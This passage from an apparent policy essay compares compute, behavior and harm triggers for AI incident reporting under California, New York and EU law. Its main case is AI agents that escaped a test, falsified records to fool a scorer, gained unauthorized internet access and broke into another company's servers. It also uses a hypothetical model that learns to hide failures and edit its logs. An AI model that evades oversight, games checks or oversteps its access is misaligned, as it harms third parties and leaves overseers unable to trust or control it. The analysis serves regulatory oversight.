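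On the other side, most of what the agents did was evasion rather than deception. They falsified records to fool a scorer, and the changes were small. A company could also dispute that the agents' behavior demonstrated a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These arguments are reasonable, but they show that a developer must find the deception, decide what the model was trying to subvert, and judge whether a remote catastrophe has become more likely before it has to report. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its evidence about the falsified records.

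It is harder to tell whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident. OpenAI describes the main model as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which doesn't show whether either model passed 10^26 FLOP. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, her claim conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

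A developer has to report an incident only if both the compute threshold and the incident definition are met. Under the state's interpretation, lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have made the July attack reportable, because the definition would still have excluded it. Adding break-ins at other companies to the definition would have been enough only if at least one of the models was above 10^26 FLOP. California would have to change both the threshold and the definition to be sure of hearing about the next such attack.

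Even a law that covered the attack might not have produced a report before the damage. Under SB 53, the 15 days would have run from 19 July to 3 August, almost two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 22 July, a day after that disclosure. A duty to report unauthorized internet access could have produced an earlier report. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI's team noticed the access in late May, the report to California would have been due by the middle of June, about four weeks before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that it had not "discovered" an incident until someone understood what the agents were doing.

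### What the November review recommends

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September, and his office published the results on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the proposals would expand incident reporting and have companies develop independently checked plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design new AI models without human input.

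The review also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing at those stages would cover unreleased models like the one that led the attack. If "all" includes developers below 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold would matter much less.

The recommendation to expand incident reporting still needs a definition of which incidents must be reported. Lawmakers could add attacks that injure nobody, cover misconduct during tests, or require reports about models below the compute threshold. Adding attacks that injure nobody would have the clearest effect on a case like Hugging Face. Covering misconduct during tests would bring earlier warnings, but also many more reports of behavior that testers had provoked on purpose.

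Before SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He was running for Congress at the time, and nobody can test the claim. The audits might at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its test environments before July.

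OpenAI has moved closer to Wiener's position. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Any change will be up to the next governor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*).

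### The same attack under EU law

The EU also uses a compute threshold to help decide who must report incidents, but sets it ten times lower. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, even if nobody is injured.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording allows both conclusions. Taking over a company's servers and copying its private data could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection rights if the data concerned people. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack also strengthens the case for reporting, because the Act clearly applies to models on the EU market.

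A similar attack could easily fall outside the duty. If Hugging Face had stopped the agents before they reached its servers, the event would probably have counted as a near miss under the Act, even though the models would have behaved almost identically. The unauthorized internet access in May would not have qualified either, unless it caused one of the listed harms. If only the unreleased model had taken part, OpenAI could have relied on the Act's exemption for research and testing, which some lawyers think already covers the July attack.

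OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, as Bastians and Herbosch note. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. His criticism appears in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI informed the office at the same time as the public, or afterward. The company published its account only a day after it had traced the attack to its own models, so even a prompt report to the office might have come after publication. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

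The duty to report already applied in July, but the office's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. The unit that evaluates models then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies to its requests for information. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta is also investigating the attack, which he can do even though OpenAI had no duty to report it.

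### What each trigger would have told the regulator

The table applies the triggers in California's law and the EU's AI Act to the July attack.

| Law and trigger | Did it apply? | When? | What would the regulator have learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, threshold | No. The 10^26 line decides who reports incidents, but crossing it requires no notice | Never | Nothing |
| California, behavior | No, according to the state, though the deception clause is open to argument | By 3 August, if it had applied | That models had escaped a test and falsified some records, in a short statement |
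| California, harm | No. There were no deaths or injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion | Never | Nothing |
| EU, threshold | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubtful for the main model, which OpenAI never planned to release | Around the start of training | A compute figure and how OpenAI had estimated it |
| EU, behavior | No. The Act has no such duty | Never | Nothing |
| EU, harm | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch | Soon after 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its models | That OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and what damage they had done |

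## Which trigger gives the best warning of misalignment?

A behavior trigger gives the most informative warning, because misbehavior is direct evidence that a model is misaligned, but it fails when nobody notices the misbehavior. A harm trigger comes after the damage, which often has a cause other than misalignment. A threshold trigger usually comes much earlier than a behavior trigger and doesn't depend on anyone noticing misbehavior, but by itself it gives a regulator almost no evidence of misalignment. Threshold notices therefore can't replace reports of misbehavior, and are more useful for deciding which developers must look for it.

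### How the triggers compare

| Test | Threshold trigger | Behavior trigger | Harm trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Fewest for now, but more as training becomes more efficient | Many, because someone has to notice the behavior | Most, because a misaligned model may not have harmed anyone yet |
| False alarms, as a warning of misalignment | Most | Fewest | Many, because accidents often have ordinary causes |
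| Lead time | Months, sometimes starting before training | Anything from months to none | None for the first accident |
| Checks by outsiders | Fairly easy for compute far above the threshold, harder for capability | Hard, because the developer holds the logs | Easy for the harm, harder for the cause |
| Avoidance | Possible, but takes skill | Easy | Hard to hide the harm, easier to dispute the cause |

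Threshold triggers probably miss the fewest dangerous models, because developers still need a lot of compute to build most leading models, though Anthropic's 2026 models show that there are exceptions at 10^26 FLOP. Behavior triggers miss more, partly because so few laws include them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the legal instruments it examined. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but the provider decides whether one matters enough to tell the AI Office. The provider has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case for accepting the model's systemic risk. Guidance for South Korea's financial sector instead treats a concern that an incident *may* occur as enough for a report. That rule should miss fewer cases but produce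 more false alarms.

Threshold notices produce the most false alarms about misalignment, unless most large models are misaligned. A behavior report is more specific, though one strange action doesn't prove that a model has a lasting tendency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the errors a model repeats on every attempt at a task from those that vary between attempts. The longer leading models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of errors that varied. The researchers expect future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and will less often come from a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal.

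A regulator that receives a behavior report should therefore ask the developer to recreate the situation many times. If Osier edits its logs in 40 of 50 repetitions, the first incident was probably not a fluke. Developers also need staff to sort real incidents from false alerts. Sidhu and colleagues expect this sorting to get harder as AI systems and the tools that monitor them grow.

The clearest advantage of thresholds is lead time. A behavior trigger can also give early warning, but only if someone understands the behavior they are seeing. For example, OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not prevent it.

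Outsiders can compare a compute figure with records of chips, but they need details from the developer to assess a behavior report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about the July attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. State laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to investigate, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

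Behavior triggers are the easiest to avoid, since a developer can choose not to look for misbehavior. Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy researcher and a law professor, similarly argue in their proposal *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that any law that applies only once a model has a dangerous property would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose that property.

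### What each notice tells a regulator

A hypothetical example can show how much each kind of notice should change a regulator's mind. Suppose developers build 1,000 models, of which 20% are dangerously capable and 10% are misaligned. Assume for now that the dangerously capable models are as likely as the others to be misaligned. Then 20 models, or 2%, are both dangerously capable and misaligned, and these are the ones the regulator most needs to find.

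Developers send a threshold notice for 90% of the dangerously capable models and 20% of the others, which makes 180 + 160 = 340 notices. A model with a notice has a 53% chance (180/340) of being dangerously capable. Its chance of being misaligned is still 10%, so its chance of being both is 0.53 × 0.10, or 5.3%.

Developers send a behavior report for 50% of the misaligned models and 5% of the aligned ones. That makes 50 reports on misaligned models and 45 on aligned ones, so the chance that a reported model is misaligned is 50/95, or 53%. The chance that it is dangerously capable stays at 20%, so the chance that it is both is 50/95 × 0.20, or 10.5%.

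For the harm trigger, suppose that 20% of the models that are both capable and misaligned cause a reportable accident within a year, and that 2% of all other models do too. The regulator would then receive about 24 reports, four of them about the capable, misaligned models it most needs to find.

| What the regulator receives | Number of models | Chance of dangerous capability | Chance of misalignment | Chance of both | How many of the 20 it covers |
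|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 2% | None |
| A threshold notice | 340 | 53% | 10% | 5.3% | 18 |
| A behavior report | 95 | 20% | 53% | 10.5% | 10 |
| A harm report | 24 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 4 |
| Both a threshold notice and a behavior report | 32 | 53% | 53% | 28% | 9 |

Threshold notices cover almost all the dangerous models, but the regulator would have to examine about 19 models for each dangerous one it found. Behavior reports would reduce that to fewer than ten, but would miss half of the dangerous models. Harm reports look strong in the table because of the invented accident rates, and all four dangerous models they reveal have already hurt someone or caused serious damage.

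The absence of a behavior report is only mildly reassuring. If a model has a threshold notice and no behavior report, its joint risk falls from 5.3% to 2.9%. It doesn't fall further because developers miss half of the misaligned models.

### Two models with the same notice

More accurate thresholds wouldn't solve the basic problem. If a capability threshold flagged every dangerously capable model and no others, the joint risk after a notice would be 10%, the same as the share of all models that are misaligned. That is slightly less than the 10.5% after a behavior report, even though the behavior trigger misses half of the misaligned models.

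Suppose Osier's developer trains a second model with the same compute, and both models get the same score on every capability test. During reinforcement learning, a faulty scoring program rewards Osier for hiding its failures, so Osier learns to deceive its developer. The second model's scoring program works properly, and that model doesn't learn to deceive. The developer would still send the Commission the same notice for both models, reporting 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for each.

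Experiments have produced similar differences between models that started out the same. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. The ordinary models rated their own misalignment at about 0.04 on average. After harmful fine-tuning on trivia, GPT-4.1 rated itself 0.56 or higher on every dimension. Self-ratings are unusual evidence, but across 15 models they correlated strongly with how harmful the models actually were (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match in rank).

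### Are capability and misalignment independent?

The available evidence doesn't show whether more capable models are more or less likely to be misaligned. In the self-rating experiment, the full-sized GPT-4.1 rated itself as more misaligned after harmful fine-tuning than its smaller versions did. That suggests larger models might be more vulnerable, though only to one kind of deliberately bad training. But OpenAI found that its more capable GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized tasks.

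*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested ten model variants for misconduct that comes from trying too hard to help. The models misbehaved in 22% to 98% of cases, and eight of the ten did so more than 65% of the time. Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models built to reason at length used deception much less than the standard versions, but their rate of open misconduct rose to around 80%. Greater capability changed how the models misbehaved but did not make them safe. California's behavior trigger covers deception but would miss a model that broke the rules openly.

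Heim and Koessler think more capable models can do more damage if they pursue the wrong aims, but may also make fewer mistakes and be harder for outsiders to manipulate. In 2024, the two researchers thought it was impossible to say which effect was stronger because the data didn't exist.

The next table allows for this uncertainty in the example. It gives the chance that a model is both dangerously capable and misaligned. In every row, 10% of all models are misaligned and developers catch half of those overall.

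| Assumption | Before any notice | After a threshold notice | After a behavior report | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and misalignment are independent | 2% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 28% |
| Capable models are misaligned more often (20%, against 7.5% of the others) | 4% | 10.6% | 21% | 47% |
| Capable models are misaligned less often (5%, against 11.25% of the others) | 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 15% |
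| Independent, but capable models hide better (developers catch 20% of the misaligned ones, against 57.5% of less capable misaligned models) | 2% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 13% |

In the first three rows, a behavior report raises the joint risk twice as much as a threshold notice. If capable models are more often misaligned, a threshold notice becomes weak evidence of misalignment, raising the chance from 10% to 14%.

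The ranking reverses in the last row. Most of the misaligned models that developers catch there are less capable, so a behavior report is weaker evidence of serious danger than a threshold notice. Behavior reports also cover only four of the 20 dangerous models. Nobody knows how far real models are from this situation. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages behind, which suggests that current models are still poor at hiding. But investigators can only study misconduct that someone has found.

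### Why a regulator might still prefer thresholds

The best reason to use threshold triggers is that a model might hide its aims. A model that did so perfectly would never trigger a behavior report, but its developer would still have to count its compute. In the last row of the table, threshold notices cover 18 of the 20 dangerous models and behavior reports cover four.

However, even if a list of 340 models includes a dangerous one, the regulator still has to work out which models are hiding something. If it relies on the developer's ordinary monitoring, it will be no better at this than the developer was. A threshold notice helps against concealment only if it leads to a better search, for example by outside testers with access to the model and its logs.

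Threshold notices also come before harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of regulating leading AI models comes from gathering evidence before dangerous properties are obvious. They oppose compute triggers, but their argument supports early notice of some kind. The value of early notice depends on what the regulator does with the time. The European Commission reports that the AI Office has received information from providers since August 2025 and held technical discussions with them about managing systemic risks. A notice can start such a discussion months before release.

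The remaining advantage of a compute threshold is that nobody has to prove misconduct, because the developer only has to count compute. Under California's deception clause, by contrast, a developer has to report only after it has drawn conclusions about deception and catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce the information needed to reach such conclusions.

A better behavior trigger could also avoid the need to determine what a model intended. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized internet access or alters its own logs, whatever the apparent reason. The developer would only have to establish what happened. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose reports of unexpected events, of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and of failures in safety or security. Their proposal would require developers to report deception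 or a loss of control, but also cases that involve neither.

### What threshold notices leave out

The main objection to relying on threshold notices is that they don't cover how a model behaves. Heim and Koessler treat compute as only a first filter. This is a good defense of notification, but anyone who uses it accepts that a notice can't replace information about behavior.

With tens of models crossing the EU threshold, notices may also become routine, and officials could start filing them without reading them closely. A higher threshold would reduce the number of notices but wouldn't make each one much more alarming. If developers sent notices for 10% of the less capable models in the example instead of 20%, the regulator would receive 260 notices rather than 340, and the joint risk after each would rise only from 5.3% to 6.9%. Routine notices would still be somewhat useful as a register,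 because officials would already know which large models exist and who is responsible for them when a whistleblower or a hacked company contacts the regulator.

Compute thresholds can also miss efficient models, which is a more serious gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which could beat many leading models at coding in 2024 but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. They also describe a developer that runs dozens or hundreds of small models together, all below the threshold, and ask why this should be safer than running one large model. In the example, if thresholds caught only 45% of the 20 dangerously capable models instead of 90%, notices would cover nine of them and the joint risk after a notice would fall to 3.6%.

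Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, adding capability tests, or designating efficient models individually, as the EU can. All three need information or staff that a simple compute rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Replacing incident reports altogether

The least burdensome design would require only threshold notices. Developers would just have to send a compute figure, and the regulator would know about most large models early. But developers wouldn't have to report deception, escapes or accidents, so the regulator would depend on them to volunteer that information. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Heim and Koessler don't recommend this design, and neither the EU nor California has adopted it.

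A capability trigger would be a better substitute than a compute trigger, but still an incomplete one. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers to report their leading models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The government would learn from these reports which models could do serious damage, but the reports for Osier and its twin would be identical.

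### Using a threshold to decide who must look

Another design uses the threshold to decide which developers must monitor their models for misbehavior and report it. In the example, compared with requiring every developer to monitor, this would cut the number of monitored models by about two-thirds, from 1,000 to 340, and the number of reports from 95 to 32. The reports would cover nine of the 20 dangerous models instead of ten.

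That trade-off depends on what share of dangerously capable models are above the threshold. If the share were half instead of 90%, only five of the 20 would be both above the threshold and the subject of a report. So the case for this design weakens as developers learn to build capable models with less compute.

OpenAI proposed a version of it in August 2026. As Constantin reports, the company wants SB 53 to cover leading models during training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would limit these to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would allow reports before any damage. OpenAI's definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But Osier edited its own developer's logs, not a third party's, so the definition would leave that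 case out, which is a large omission for detecting misalignment.

A duty to look for risks also needs minimum standards. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a developer has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law doesn't specify what the assessment must include, the developer has an incentive to do a weak one or skip it. They suggest periodic reports on unreleased models, and a brief initial notice when a full report would distract staff from an emergency. Companies could also combine and anonymize some reports, so that developers don't look worse for searching carefully.

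Other industries have dealt with the same incentive. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that the Basel II banking rules use near-miss data to manage risk. India's planned national AI incident database would also accept reports without threatening penalties. But protecting companies that report does little if there are no consequences for staying silent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report.

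### Dropping the compute gate for serious behavior

Lawmakers could instead require any developer to report sufficiently serious misbehavior, however much compute the model used. This would cover smaller companies, startups that fine-tune someone else's model, efficient models, and the smaller models of large developers.

The design would be expensive if every developer had to monitor its models closely. In the example, monitoring the 660 models below the threshold would reveal only one additional dangerous model. The law could instead require only developers above the threshold to search for misbehavior, while requiring all developers to report any serious misbehavior they discover. A small company would then have no costs until it found something.

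This compromise would still miss small companies that never look for problems. It would also need a short, clear list of reportable events, since a startup can't hire lawyers to decide whether an odd log entry "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that a wider range of incidents can be reportable as long as the reports are simple and only the worst cases require more burdensome disclosures.

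### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI companies, regardless of how much compute any particular model used. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

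They argue that a spending rule would be easier for lawmakers to keep up to date, because the list of leading companies and their budgets changes more slowly than AI technology. The rule would also avoid some difficult questions about counting. For example, a company might use a model above the compute threshold to invent a more efficient design, then train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers writing a compute rule would have to decide whether to treat the successor as if it were above the threshold too, while a spending rule would cover the company either way.

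Under this approach, a company would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous new propensities in any model it was training, storing or using, and describe its tests and precautions. Between these reports, it might have to disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. Osier's developer would have to disclose Osier's misbehavior in the third week of training as well as in the seventh, and would also have to report on its smaller models.

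This is probably the best basis for a duty to check for misalignment. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a misaligned model can compromise the models it helps to create, so a rule applied to one model at a time could miss how misalignment spreads between them.

The obvious way to avoid the rule is to split the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few developers are near the frontier that a split would be easy to notice. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should regulate AI behind the frontier, including dangerous models from smaller companies. A spending trigger alone would also not give the regulator automatic notice before an unusually large training run.

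They consider a mixed design a sensible intermediate step. A company would come under the law by training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and its duties would then apply to its activities as a whole. If California extended its reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, the duty would apply even when the model that misbehaved was below the threshold.

Smaller companies would still need a separate rule. Suppose a startup spends $50 million on AI and discovers that its model has secretly copied itself to an outside server. Neither the spending trigger nor the mixed design would require the startup to tell anyone, unless it had also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Requiring every developer to report serious misbehavior it discovers would cover the startup, which would only have to write a short report.
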